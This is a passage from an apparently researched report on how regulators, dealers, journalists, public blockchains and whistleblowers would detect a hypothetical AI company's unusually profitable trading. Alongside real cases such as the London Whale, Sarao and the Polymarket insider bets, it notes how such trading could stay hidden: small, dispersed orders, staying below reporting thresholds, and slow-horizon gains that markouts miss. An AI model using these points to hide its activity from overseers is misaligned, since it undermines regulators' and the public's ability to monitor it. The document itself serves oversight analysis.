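| Share of hedge fund advisers that report as large | 26% | 9% |
| Share of hedge fund assets they manage | 92% | 81% |

*SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that under a proposal, about 1,700 advisers, or 43% of current filers, would stop filing, and another 390 hedge fund managers would report once a year instead of quarterly. The proposal would also drop some questions about the volatility of a fund's returns and shorten the list of events that managers must report within 72 hours.

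By early December 2026 the regulators had adopted none of these increases. In *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), dated 31 August, the CFTC and SEC delayed a stricter, more detailed version of the form for the fourth time, to July 2027. In *Form PF Compliance Date Extended for 4th Time* (2026), the hedge fund trade body AIMA wrote that it expects them to settle the new thresholds before then.

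In November, the SEC completed a related change, raising the size below which an investment adviser counts as a "small entity" from $25 million to $1 billion (Almazora, 2026, *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*). About two-thirds of registered advisers now qualify, up from about 3%. The change exempts no one from reporting, but the SEC must consider the effect on small entities when it writes new rules.

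### Lower costs or a clearer view

Supporters of higher thresholds say the reports cost too much for what regulators learn from them. SEC chair Paul Atkins said earlier changes to Form PF distracted advisers from investing, "often without a commensurate benefit to regulators' use of the collected data" (quoted in Orrick, 2026). The estimates give this argument some support. If regulators mainly want to know whether hedge funds could endanger the financial system, they lose little by excusing 1,700 advisers who together manage about 2% of private fund assets.

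Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, objected to the delays more than to any particular reporting threshold. When the SEC postponed the stricter Form PF in 2025, she said it was delaying the changes for "as long as it takes – to undo them", according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*. She made a similar complaint about the short-position rule. In their August release, the CFTC and SEC conceded that they would have to manage without the extra information if a major market event occurred during the latest delay.

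The share of assets covered is a poor measure of how well the reports would reveal an extraordinary new trader, because such a trader may start small. A hedge fund manager that grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in a year would start filing quarterly reports during that growth under the current rules, but would still file only once a year under the proposal. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund passed through this range before it came to manage more than $20 billion.

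A change to the large-trader rule would matter more to an AI company that traded its own money. If it traded $40 million of shares a day, it would have to register now but probably not after a fivefold increase in the rule's thresholds. The SEC could still follow its trades in the audit trail, but would no longer have a form naming the company behind them and its affiliates.

Lower thresholds would identify more traders but would not reveal how much those traders earned or how they chose their trades. Regulators keep most of the reports confidential, including Form PF, the only one that includes returns. The public filings name large holders of American shares. A journalist who found an AI company's first Form 13F would learn that the company had a large portfolio at the end of the previous year, but not whether it had made or lost money on it.

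## How the firms on the other side of the trades notice

A market maker can spot an unusually good trader without seeing any regulatory report, because it loses money to that trader. If an AI company buys a share just before the price rises, the seller misses the gain. Firms that trade all day measure these losses order by order, so some may recognise a skilled trader within days.

### Why informed traders cost market makers money

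A market maker that buys at $99.90 and sells at $100.10 earns 20 cents whenever one customer sells to it and another buys. It loses money if the buyer knows the share will soon be worth $101. Such a buyer trades only when the market maker's price is wrong, and economists call the resulting losses *adverse selection*.

In 1985 Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed how market makers would set prices to cover these losses. In a simple version of their model, a share will turn out to be worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. A fraction *m* of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. Since an order to buy makes $101 a little more likely, the market maker charges what the share is worth on average *given that someone wants to buy it*. The gap between its two prices is then:

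gap = *m* × ($101 − $99)

If 10% of traders are informed, the gap is 20 cents. Out of every ten buyers, on average nine are uninformed and each pay 10 cents too much, for a total of 90 cents. The tenth pays $100.10 for a share worth $101 and gains the same 90 cents. The market maker breaks even, so the informed trader's profit comes from the uninformed customers.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, considered how fast an informed trader's knowledge would enter the price. One insider knows what the share will be worth, other people trade at random, and market makers see only everyone's combined orders. They set the price as follows:

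price = *p*₀ + λ × net purchases, where λ = σ_v ÷ (2σ_u)

Here *p*₀ is the price before trading, σ_v is the standard deviation of the share's eventual value, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the random traders' net purchases. Prices move more per share bought when the eventual value is more uncertain and when there is less random trading.

Suppose σ_v is $2 and σ_u is 100,000 shares, so that each 10,000 shares of net buying raises the price by 10 cents. An insider who knows that the share is worth $2 more than its price would buy 100,000 shares. This raises the price by $1 on average, so the insider makes $1 a share, or $100,000. After this single round, the price reflects half of the insider's knowledge. If trading is continuous, the insider buys gradually, and the price reflects more of the knowledge at a constant rate until it reflects all of it at the end.

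In Kyle's model, market makers correct the price without learning who the insider is. Random traders provide what he calls "camouflage", and if they trade twice as much, the insider can also trade and earn twice as much without any extra effect on prices. The market makers still break even, but only because they know from the start how much an insider might know. Real market makers would not know this about an unannounced AI, so they would probably set their prices too generously at first and lose money until they adjusted.

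A simulation in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) suggests that these losses would be worst if the AI were far ahead of everyone else. Informed orders hurt the simulated market makers most when few other traders were informed. When many traders were informed, prices became accurate enough to make up for the losses.

### Markouts

Dealers measure adverse selection with the *markout*, which compares the price of a trade with the market price a fixed time later. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it from the dealer's side:

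- If the dealer sold: markout = sale price − later price
- If the dealer bought: markout = later price − purchase price

The later price is usually the mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. If a dealer sells a client 10,000 shares at $100.00 and the mid-price is $100.08 five minutes later, the markout is −8 cents a share, or −8 basis points. The dealer has lost $800 if it hasn't yet bought the shares back.

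One such loss means nothing. If the share's price typically moves by 20 basis points in five minutes (one standard deviation), an 8-point move is well within ordinary variation. The dealer can test a client's average markout with the same t-statistic that investors use to test a fund's returns. The number of independent trades it needs is:

trades needed = (t × standard deviation ÷ average loss)²

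| Dealer's average loss per trade | Trades to reach t = 3 | Trades to reach t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 basis points | 57 | 157 |
| 2 basis points | 900 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 basis points | 14,400 | 40,000 |

A client who cost the dealer 8 basis points a trade and traded 100 times a day would reach 5 on the second day. At 2 basis points, it would take five weeks. Splitting large orders into pieces would make it take longer, because pieces traded within the same few minutes share the same price move and together count as little more than one trade.

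A dealer should also exclude price moves unrelated to the client's knowledge, because only the remaining move is evidence about the client. *Quality-Adjusted Hit-Ratio Targeting in Corporate Bond Market Making* (2026) recommends subtracting the effects of the overall market, interest earned over time and other known influences on a bond's price.

A dealer using markouts over a few minutes can detect fast traders much more easily than slow ones. Suppose an AI picks shares that rise by an average of 2% over the next 20 trading days, and that the gain arrives evenly. The average gain in the first five minutes is only about 0.13 basis points, and a dealer would need roughly 600,000 trades to detect it at a t-statistic of 5. If the dealer measured the gain over the full 20 days, it would need only about 390 independent trades. But a market maker has usually passed the shares on long before then,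 so most of the loss falls on other investors, who have no reason to trace it to the AI.

### Recent attempts to detect informed orders

Dealers call orders that are likely to lose them money "toxic". In *Detecting Toxic Flow*, Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023) tried to predict, as each order arrived, whether it would be toxic. They used 462,023 euro-dollar trades, worth about €8.3 billion, that six clients made with the currency broker LMAX between June and October 2022. They counted a trade as toxic if the client could have closed it at a profit within a set time.

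By this definition, 6.6% of trades were toxic within one second, 38.2% within ten seconds and 71.0% within 70 seconds. Not all of the clients had predicted how the exchange rate would move. A price that moves at random will eventually change enough in either direction to make a trade briefly profitable, so the proportion rises towards 100% as the window gets longer.

The researchers gave a neural network 183 facts about each trade, including the state of the market, the client's current position and how often the client's past trades had been toxic. They measured how often it ranked a random toxic trade above a random harmless one; guessing would score 50%. The network had the best average score of the four methods they tried at every time window, though its accuracy fell as the window lengthened. Because many firms treat toxicity as a fixed trait of the client, the researchers included a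 simple running average of past toxic trades, which scored close to 50%. However, the network did substantially worse without information about individual clients. Client information therefore helped, but only in combination with information about the market.

The six clients were also fairly similar, with toxic shares of 64% to 75% after 70 seconds. Exceptional traders are easier to pick out from a larger group. *Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026) studied 147,113 accounts on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes every order with the account's address. Zhai took the 2,314 accounts that had placed at least 100 suitable orders in the first ten days of July 2026 and scored each on the average price move in the ten seconds after its orders.

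The ranking largely held up over the next ten days, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two periods. Ten-day scores are noisy, so even a perfectly stable ranking would have produced only about 0.65. After adjustment for market conditions and order size, the lower three-quarters of accounts had similar scores, while the top 5% gained an average of 3.11 basis points. Zhai found that watching the top tenth improved forecasts of the next second's price, raising the share of variation explained from 10.88% to 12.31%. These traders did not necessarily have private information, since an account that places many large orders can push the price in its own favour.

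### Known clients and anonymous exchanges

Both studies depended on knowing who had placed each order. A currency dealer or a bank selling a swap knows which client has asked for a price. A retail broker also knows its customers, but it may send their orders to a market maker that sees only the broker's name. Most stock and futures exchanges are anonymous, and a market maker there can calculate its markout on every trade but can't easily add up the trades of one successful buyer.

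Researchers have tried to measure informed trading from anonymous data instead. One measure, the probability of informed trading, relies on imbalances between the numbers of buy and sell orders. A faster version, VPIN, became popular, but *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) recounts that Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko attributed most of its forecasting power to its correlation with trading activity, a claim VPIN's inventors deny.

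*ForesightFlow* (2026) nevertheless maintains that informed trading leaves detectable signs in order data alone. A study by Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Vyacheslav Fos is a reason for caution. It examined investors who bought large stakes in companies and later listed the purchases on Schedule 13D, which showed exactly when these informed buyers had traded. Standard measures of adverse selection were *lower* on those days, partly because the investors had chosen to buy when many other people were trading.

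Even so, traders can sometimes recognise a large participant by its habits. *Optimal hedging of an informed broker facing many traders* (2025) notes that some can detect recurring patterns in how a broker trades between banks, especially if the broker is a major supplier of prices. They might learn from these patterns that one firm was behind many orders, but not its name.

### How counterparties respond

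A dealer that suspects a client is well informed doesn't have to find out why. In the simplest version of the decision rule that Cartea and colleagues use, it keeps a trade on its own books only if the chance that the trade is toxic is below this level:

half the gap between buying and selling prices ÷ expected loss if toxic

If a broker earns $5 per million euros from half the gap between its buying and selling prices, and expects the price to move against it by $20 when a trade is toxic, it should keep trades with less than a 25% chance of being toxic. It passes the others on by making the same trade in the wider market, which leaves someone else with the risk. *A Simple Strategy to Deal with Toxic Flow* (2025) offers another such rule, which brokers can train directly on their own data.

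The dealer can also quote the client a worse price or offer to trade a smaller amount. Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* that dealers routinely face informed clients, and that researchers have built models that sort clients into tiers with different prices. Many currency dealers also reserve a brief "last look", in which they can reject a trade after the client has accepted the price. A market maker on an anonymous exchange can't single out one trader, so it has to widen its bid-ask spread or offer fewer shares to everyone.

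Some firms would rather keep a skilled client and copy the client's trades. *Strategic Learning and Trading in Broker-Mediated Markets* (Aqsha, Drissi and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2024) models a broker who estimates what a client knows from the client's orders. In the model, this information is worth about as much to the broker as transaction costs, and the client earns less because the broker trades on it too. Other clients may also benefit. Zhai cites research in which Andrea Barbon and colleagues found that brokers told other clients when a fund had to sell, so that those clients could trade against it.

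An AI company that traded through dealers might therefore be offered worse prices within weeks, because each dealer would have learned that the client was good at predicting prices. If a dealer also knew that the client belonged to an AI company, it would have a commercial reason to be curious about the company's models. Regulators and the public would not learn of the trading from dealers' usual responses, though a dealer that suspected the client of trading on inside information might have to file a report.

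### The London Whale

In 2012 hedge funds worked out that JPMorgan had taken an enormous position before the bank's main regulator understood it. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, traded credit default swaps in London. These contracts work like insurance against a company failing to repay its debts. In late 2011 the office made about $400 million when the parent of American Airlines went bankrupt, and the gain drew little public attention.

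Over the next three months, the office tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion. It sold so much insurance on one index of American companies that insuring the whole index became cheaper than insuring its companies one by one. Hedge funds noticed and bought the cheap insurance. They suspected a single large seller, and because a small group of dealers handled these contracts, word spread that it was JPMorgan. Traders nicknamed the man behind the position, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale".

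Some of the firms on the other side of JPMorgan's trades spoke to reporters, and the story appeared in early April 2012. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed it as a "tempest in a teapot", but four weeks later the bank announced a $2 billion loss, which eventually exceeded $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had learned of the problem from the press. Earlier reports from the bank had shown its trading office breaking risk limits, but the regulator hadn't followed them up. JPMorgan later paid about $1 billion in penalties.

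### Navinder Sarao

Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in west London. He made about $40 million from these futures between 2010 and 2014, according to the *Criminal Complaint* by FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015). Journalist Liam Vaughan's book *Flash Crash* puts Sarao's total trading gains at $70 million, according to CMT Association's *Liam Vaughan*.

Sarao often used software to spoof the market. On 27 April 2010, he placed five orders to sell a total of 2,700 contracts slightly above the market price, when the average order in a sample was for seven. His software changed these orders 1,967 times in under seven minutes to keep them close to the price without trading, and then cancelled them. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and the price tended to fall, which let Sarao profit from his real trades. He bought and sold $11.3 billion of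 futures that day and made $821,389, or about 0.7 basis points of his turnover. That small loss was spread among everyone who had traded with him anonymously, so it would have been very hard for any of them to notice.

Sarao's cancelled orders were much easier to see. CME, the Chicago exchange where he traded, contacted him about them in March 2009. A year later it told his broker that its system had produced 1,613 error messages in five minutes, which LaBerta believed came from traders trying to accept offers that Sarao had already withdrawn. Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did. CME wrote to him again on 6 May 2010, and he told his broker that he had called the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass". That July the German exchange Eurex asked whether he used software to enter and delete orders, and he replied that he did it all by hand.

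CME's letter was dated the day of the "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Sarao changed orders for more than 20 million contracts that day, more than the rest of the market combined. His offers made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell for over two hours before the crash, though experts dispute whether they helped cause it. Regulators studied the crash for five months but didn't consider fake orders by individuals, because they used incomplete data, according to Bloomberg.

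An outsider, whom The Spectator describes as a junior employee at a Chicago trading house, found the pattern instead while looking through data from the day of the crash. He spent hundreds of hours on the analysis and took it to the CFTC as an anonymous whistleblower, according to *Nav Sarao Futures Limited PLC*, by his law firm, Hagens Berman. British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, six years after CME first contacted him. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to forfeit $12.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing* (2016). He helped the government identify other cheats, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

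### How far these cases apply to a profitable AI

JPMorgan and Sarao both attracted attention much more through their effect on the market than through their profits. The hedge funds saw a distorted price in JPMorgan's case, and the exchanges and the whistleblower saw an extraordinary number of cancelled orders in Sarao's. JPMorgan's office drew little notice when it made $400 million and became famous while it was losing money. Sarao made about $879,000 on the day of the flash crash, a small sum in a market where he alone could trade billions of dollars in a day.

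An AI company that built up a position as large as JPMorgan's would probably attract the same kind of attention, and its dealers would know who it was. An AI that learned to spoof would probably draw questions from an exchange, perhaps within months, although Sarao's case suggests that questions alone might not stop it. Neither case is a good guide to an AI that traded lawfully and in amounts too small to distort prices, because its counterparties would have only their markouts as evidence.

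Dealers that kept losing to a lawful and very accurate client would also have less reason to tell anyone. The hedge funds could profit from JPMorgan's mistake, and the CFTC can pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. These dealers would have no offence to report, and if they had learned to copy the client's trades, they would have a good reason to keep quiet.

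## How journalists, lawsuits and public ledgers bring profits to light

Even if dealers keep quiet about a client who beats them, journalists can learn of a large trading profit through funds' letters to investors, companies' published accounts, or people who have seen the trades and are willing to talk. On some newer markets, anyone can look up a winning account online, but not its owner's name.

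### How profits reach the press

| Source | What it can reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to investors | A fund's return | Weeks: Situational Awareness reported its first-half return after 24 days |
| Quarterly holdings filings | Shares held on one day, but not the profit on them | 45 days after the quarter, or more than a year for some first filings |
| Bankers and rivals | The rough size and direction of a position, and sometimes the gain | About a month for SoftBank's options in 2020 |
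| Documents for lenders and bond investors | A whole firm's revenue and losses | Weeks: Jane Street's July 2026 loss came out in August |
| Current and former staff | The strategy and the people behind it | Unpredictable: DeepMind's trading project came out after about ten years |
| Court papers | What a single strategy earned | Months or years, and only if someone sues |
| Company accounts | Gains and losses over a quarter | 40 days after the quarter for SoftBank |

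A private AI company that traded its own money would produce few of these documents, because it would have no fund investors to write to and no duty to publish accounts. Its shareholders and lenders would still see its finances, and they would probably ask about a large income that didn't come from customers. A listed company has to publish its results, but it can report a trading gain under a general heading such as investment income.

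Court papers can be unusually specific about trading profits, because a firm that accuses former staff of taking a strategy has to show what the strategy was worth. A lawsuit Jane Street brought in 2024 revealed how much it was making from Indian options. The firm would otherwise have had no reason to discuss those trades in public.

### SoftBank's options in 2020

In August 2020, SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate known for investing in technology start-ups, announced a new unit to trade publicly listed securities. Bloomberg reported that month that the unit might invest tens of billions of dollars and would use financing structures that kept SoftBank out of public shareholding disclosures (Alpeyev and Hyuga, 2020, *SoftBank stock slides after it’s unmasked as ‘Nasdaq whale’*).

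Options specialists could see the size, time and price of some very large trades before anyone had publicly named a buyer, but the data didn't include a name. Bloomberg's *Giant Trader Footprints Leave Trail to Tech Options Plays* dates the most likely ones to 5 August. They were purchases of *call spreads* on Microsoft, Facebook, Adobe and other technology companies. In a call spread, the trader buys a call at one price and sells another at a higher price, which makes the bet cheaper but limits the gain. The Microsoft spread cost $6.75 a share and would pay at most $20, if the shares rose to $240 or more. A strategist at the bank RBC put the total cost of the August trades at more than $1 billion, and the data firm Trade Alert put it at about $1.4 billion.

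People on Wall Street talked widely about the buying over the next few weeks. Banks that sold the calls had to buy the underlying shares to protect themselves, which helped push up already rising share prices. Goldman Sachs calculated that daily trading in calls on individual US shares averaged $335 billion by face value, more than three times the 2017–2019 average. Many investors thought some of the purchases were far too big to come from amateurs.

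The Financial Times named SoftBank on Friday 4 September, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank unmasked as 'Nasdaq whale' that stoked tech rally* (2020). If SoftBank made the trades of 5 August, reporters took 30 days to identify it. The Irish Times' reprint of the story, under the same title, quotes a banker, a hedge fund manager and a person familiar with SoftBank's trades. The last of these said the scale of the buying was making even some people inside SoftBank nervous.

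The Financial Times soon added that SoftBank had spent about $4 billion on options and had paper gains of about $4 billion. SoftBank's shareholders were unhappy because they had little idea what risks the company was taking. Its market value fell by as much as $17 billion, more than four times the reported gain.

SoftBank's accounts, published on 9 November, showed that at the end of September it held calls worth $4.7 billion on shares with a face value of $72.1 billion. It had also sold calls on $47.6 billion of shares and bet against stock indices. NZ Herald, in another reprint from the Financial Times, reports that the $4 billion gain on derivatives had turned into a $2.7 billion loss by that date. Losses on shares brought the unit's total loss for the quarter to $3.7 billion. Anyone reading only the accounts would not have known about the earlier gain.

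SoftBank disputed that it had moved the market. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Reveals Details of Controversial Derivatives Trading* (2020) quotes Rajeev Misra, the head of SoftBank's Vision Fund, as saying, "We're not even a dolphin, forget being a whale." Whether or not he was right, reporters found SoftBank because its purchases were large and concentrated in a few famous companies. Its method was also easy to understand, since it had bet on technology shares while they were rising. An AI company that spent $4 billion in the same way could expect similar attention. If it spread the money over thousands of shares and traded in small amounts, bankers and rivals would have much less to talk about.

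### Accounts that anyone can see

A blockchain is a public record of transactions kept by many computers. Users appear under addresses, which are long strings of characters, and don't have to give their names. On Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, users buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 6 cents implies a chance of about 6%. Some cryptocurrency exchanges, including Hyperliquid, also publish their users' trades.

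On an ordinary stock exchange, the public can see that a trade took place but not which other trades the same person made. On Polymarket, anyone can see everything an account has done, including when it opened, what it bet on and how much it won. They can therefore do the kind of analysis that otherwise requires a broker's records or the Consolidated Audit Trail.

Finding an account's owner is harder. Analysts look for accounts that received money from the same source, traded at similar times, or sent their winnings to the same deposit address at a cryptocurrency exchange. These patterns can show that one person probably controls several accounts. The exchange that pays out the money may have checked the customer's identity, and investigators can demand the name, but the public usually can't.

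### The French trader and the 2024 US election

In August 2024 a Polymarket account called Fredi9999 began betting millions of dollars that Donald Trump would win the presidential election. Its owner spread the purchases over weeks to avoid moving the price. But other traders recognised the account and stopped offering good prices when it was buying, as a dealer might with a well-informed client. The owner then opened three more accounts in September and October to make the purchases less obvious.

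The Wall Street Journal reported on the four accounts on 18 October, at least about two months after the first bets. The blockchain showed that the same cryptocurrency exchange had funded all of them. Many people suspected an attempt to manipulate the odds to make Trump look like the likely winner. The accounts eventually held roughly a quarter of all contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College and more than two-fifths of those on him winning the popular vote.

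After an investigation, Polymarket announced on 24 October that the owner of the four accounts was a French national with a background in finance, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024). It found no evidence of manipulation. The trader, who uses the pseudonym Théo, had by then emailed the Journal. To check that Théo controlled the accounts, a reporter asked Théo to bet on whether Taylor Swift would announce a pregnancy that year. One of the accounts placed a small bet within minutes.

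Estimates of the profit rose after the election as analysts found more accounts. Bloomberg first reported $48 million. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis then linked nine accounts by their funding, timing and withdrawals, and put the profit at $78.7 million, according to The Block. A tenth account raised the figure to $83.5 million, according to Fox Business' *Election 'whale' bettor made much more on Trump win than originally thought*, and a suspected eleventh had made another $2.1 million. That would bring the total to $85.6 million, in line with the more than $85 million reported in Bloomberg's *New Analysis Boosts Trump Whale’s Polymarket Haul to $85 Million* (2024).

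None of this analysis explains why Théo was so confident, but *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump’s Win* (Packer, 2024) reprints an interview by Joe Nocera of The Free Press that does. Théo thought some Trump supporters were hiding their views from pollsters, and paid the polling firm YouGov to ask people in three swing states how they expected their *neighbours* to vote. In Michigan, respondents favoured Kamala Harris by 49% to 46%, but expected their neighbours to favour Trump by 52% to 37%. After seeing the results, Théo raised the stake from $30 million to $80 million.

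YouGov's Ashley Grosse knew Théo's name but didn't know about the bets. People watching Polymarket could see the bets, but they learned about the private poll and how Théo had made the forecast only because Théo chose to tell reporters. Théo's real name is still not public. The French gambling regulator looked into Polymarket, not the trader, and Polymarket soon stopped taking bets from France.

### The bets on Maduro's removal

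In the early hours of 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Soon afterwards Tyson Brody, a researcher, found a Polymarket account that had become the largest holder of contracts on Maduro leaving office that month. Brody's post about it quickly went viral, according to Fortune (2026). The account was about a week old and had bet only on Venezuela. The night before the capture, the market price still implied a chance of around 6% that Maduro would be removed by the end of January.

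Amateur investigators tried to identify the account's owner and failed. BeInCrypto's *Polymarket Insider on Venezuela Bet Allegedly Linked to Trump’s World Liberty Financial* (2026) reported that some blockchain analysts had pointed to possible links with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company connected to the Trump family. Chainalysis told NPR (2026) that it couldn't identify the owner, but that the account was cashing out through American exchanges.

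On 23 April, 110 days after the raid, US authorities announced charges against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who had helped plan it. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that Van Dyke staked about $33,000 on some 13 bets and made $409,881 in profit. According to the indictment, Van Dyke withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid, sent most of the proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault and then put them into a new brokerage account. Three days after the raid, Van Dyke allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account.

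The public found the account first, but the case began when Polymarket reported the trades to the government, according to the Associated Press' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro's capture* (2026). It was the first time US authorities had brought criminal charges over bets on a prediction market (The Public's Radio, 2026), and the CFTC's first insider trading case over such contracts.

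Van Dyke pleaded not guilty and asked the judge to dismiss the charges, but the case went to trial on 8 December 2026. The defence told the jury that he had used no secret information and that the bets came before anyone had ordered Maduro's seizure. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* that the trial must also address whether the contracts count as swaps. The answer could affect how far federal derivatives law applies to prediction markets.

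### Bets by technology company staff

US authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a security engineer at Google, in May 2026. Prosecutors say Spagnuolo used unpublished search data to bet on who would appear in Google's annual list of top searches, and made more than $1.2 million through a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). Other Polymarket users had singled out the account in December 2025 because it had won almost all of its bets on the list.

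In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. His defence is that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

The same account had reportedly also won about $150,000 by predicting when Google would release a Gemini AI model. Polymarket offers many contracts on which company will have the best model or release one by a certain date, and staff at AI companies often know the answer early. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. If someone won repeatedly on these contracts, people would probably suspect that an AI company had leaked a release date, but the bets would not reveal what the model could do.

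The exchanges have responded with more checks. Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). Kalshi announced that it would ask traders in some sensitive markets about their jobs, and set up a way for whistleblowers to report suspected insiders. It also looks into small bets, such as a handful it was examining in October 2026 that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, 2026, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*).

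### Small public profits and large private ones

The profit from the bet on Maduro's capture was about a thousandth of JPMorgan's $400 million gain on the American Airlines bankruptcy. Yet it led to news stories and calls for new laws within days, while JPMorgan's gain drew little public attention. Théo told The Free Press that he had made another $16 million earlier in 2024 by trading in ordinary markets. Nobody appears to have written about those profits until he mentioned them.

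The public ledger accounts for much of the difference, but the bets were also easy to understand. A new account had bet on a secret military raid and won twelve times its stake. The market was so small that about $30,000 made the account the largest holder. The same sum spent on options in a large American company would go unnoticed among the day's trades, and a gain in credit derivatives would interest readers less than a winning bet on a president's capture.

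These comparisons have a serious weakness because they include only known cases. News archives don't cover a trader who made $400,000 on Polymarket without attracting attention, or a trading firm that made $400 million without anyone talking. The cases show that a small profit on a public ledger can become news within hours, but not how often this happens. The cryptocurrency news site CoinGape reported that three new accounts made about $630,000 between them on Maduro's removal. The indictment's figure is close to the profit of the largest account alone, and the owners of the other two have had far less attention.

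Hindsight makes the problem worse. Daniel Taylor, who studies insider trading at the Wharton School, told NPR that "it's easier in hindsight to pick out things that look suspicious." People searched for bets on Maduro after the raid, when they knew which accounts had won, and some of those winners may have been lucky.

Known cases also make discovery look faster than it is. Suppose 100 secret trading operations start on the same day, each with a 10% chance of coming to light in any year. After three years, the public would know about roughly 27 of them. Those 27 would have taken an average of about two years to come to light, but the average for all 100 would be ten years.

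Researchers could use a public ledger to correct for part of this, by listing every Polymarket account that made more than $400,000 and counting how many the press had written about. Nobody can make such a list for private trading firms, so researchers have to use judgement to estimate the chance that a firm's profit stays hidden.

### Whistleblowers and the number of people who know

Someone inside a company can reveal a profit that appears in no public document. The SEC and CFTC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the agencies collect in a case. To qualify, a person must volunteer original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

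Suppose an employee of an AI lab tells the SEC that a colleague made $10 million by illegally trading on news of an unannounced model. The SEC can seek the $10 million and a penalty of up to three times that amount. If it collected the full $40 million, the employee would receive between $4 million and $12 million. But if the company had made the $10 million lawfully, there would be no penalty and therefore no award. US rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff reporting possible violations to the SEC, but an employee who told a journalist about lawful trading could still be sued.

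The SEC received 24,980 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The CFTC received 1,744. Regulators would have to notice a tip about an AI company's trading among thousands of others, but they could act much more easily on one from a named employee with documents than on an anonymous suspicion.

The more people know about a profit, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within *T* years is:

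chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *T*)

The table assumes that *p* is 1%.

| People who know | Leak within one year | Leak within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 500 | 99% | Almost certain |

DeepMind's trading project had more than 20 staff and took about ten years to reach the press. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking it each year, a project with 20 people would have had an 87% chance of coming out in that time. But one case can't establish the rate, and other estimates are far lower. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed conspiracies to estimate that each person has about a four in a million chance of leaking a secret each year. At that rate, a secret known to 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of leaking in three years. Grimes counted very large groups of people who might have known, which lowers the estimate,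 but he also used conspiracies that had already come out, which raises it.

Colleagues also influence one another. They may all stay quiet out of loyalty or because they own shares in the company, or several may leave together after a dispute. A few insiders with their own brokerage accounts could trade without involving anyone else at work, whereas a company that traded on a large scale would need accountants, lawyers and staff to deal with its brokers. Most of these people would know about the profits but not how the model worked, so a journalist who wanted to explain them would need a source among the few who understood the model.

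## What an inquiry can establish about the source of the profits

Investigators can order people to hand over documents and answer questions, so they don't need a source who is willing to talk. They may still not find out why a set of trades made money, even if they learn everything else about it.

### What investigators can demand

The SEC's staff can ask anyone for information, but nobody has to answer until the agency opens a formal investigation. Staff can then issue subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or testify under oath. They could demand an AI company's emails, its contracts with brokers, the code that sent its trading orders, and the logs of employees' prompts and the model's responses. The CFTC has similar powers over derivatives. Criminal prosecutors can also get search warrants and, for some crimes, a judge's permission to tap phones.

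In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The SEC could therefore question a company about unusually large profits even if they were lawful. Individuals can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but a company has no such right and must produce its records.

Some regulators also collect descriptions of trading algorithms from firms they don't suspect of anything.

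| Where | What the rules require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Investment firms that trade by algorithm must tell their regulator, which can ask for a description of their strategies, trading limits, risk controls and tests | Companies that trade their own money through a broker often fall outside the rule |
| China | Traders who use automated programmes must report the source of their money, the type and main content of their strategy, their fastest order rate and the name and developer of their software | A general description of the strategy can be enough |
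| India | Exchanges register algorithms and attach an identifier to their orders; anyone who sells an algorithm with hidden logic must keep a research report on it | The research report stays with the seller |
| US | Traders have no general duty to describe or register an algorithm | Investigators must ask for details case by case |

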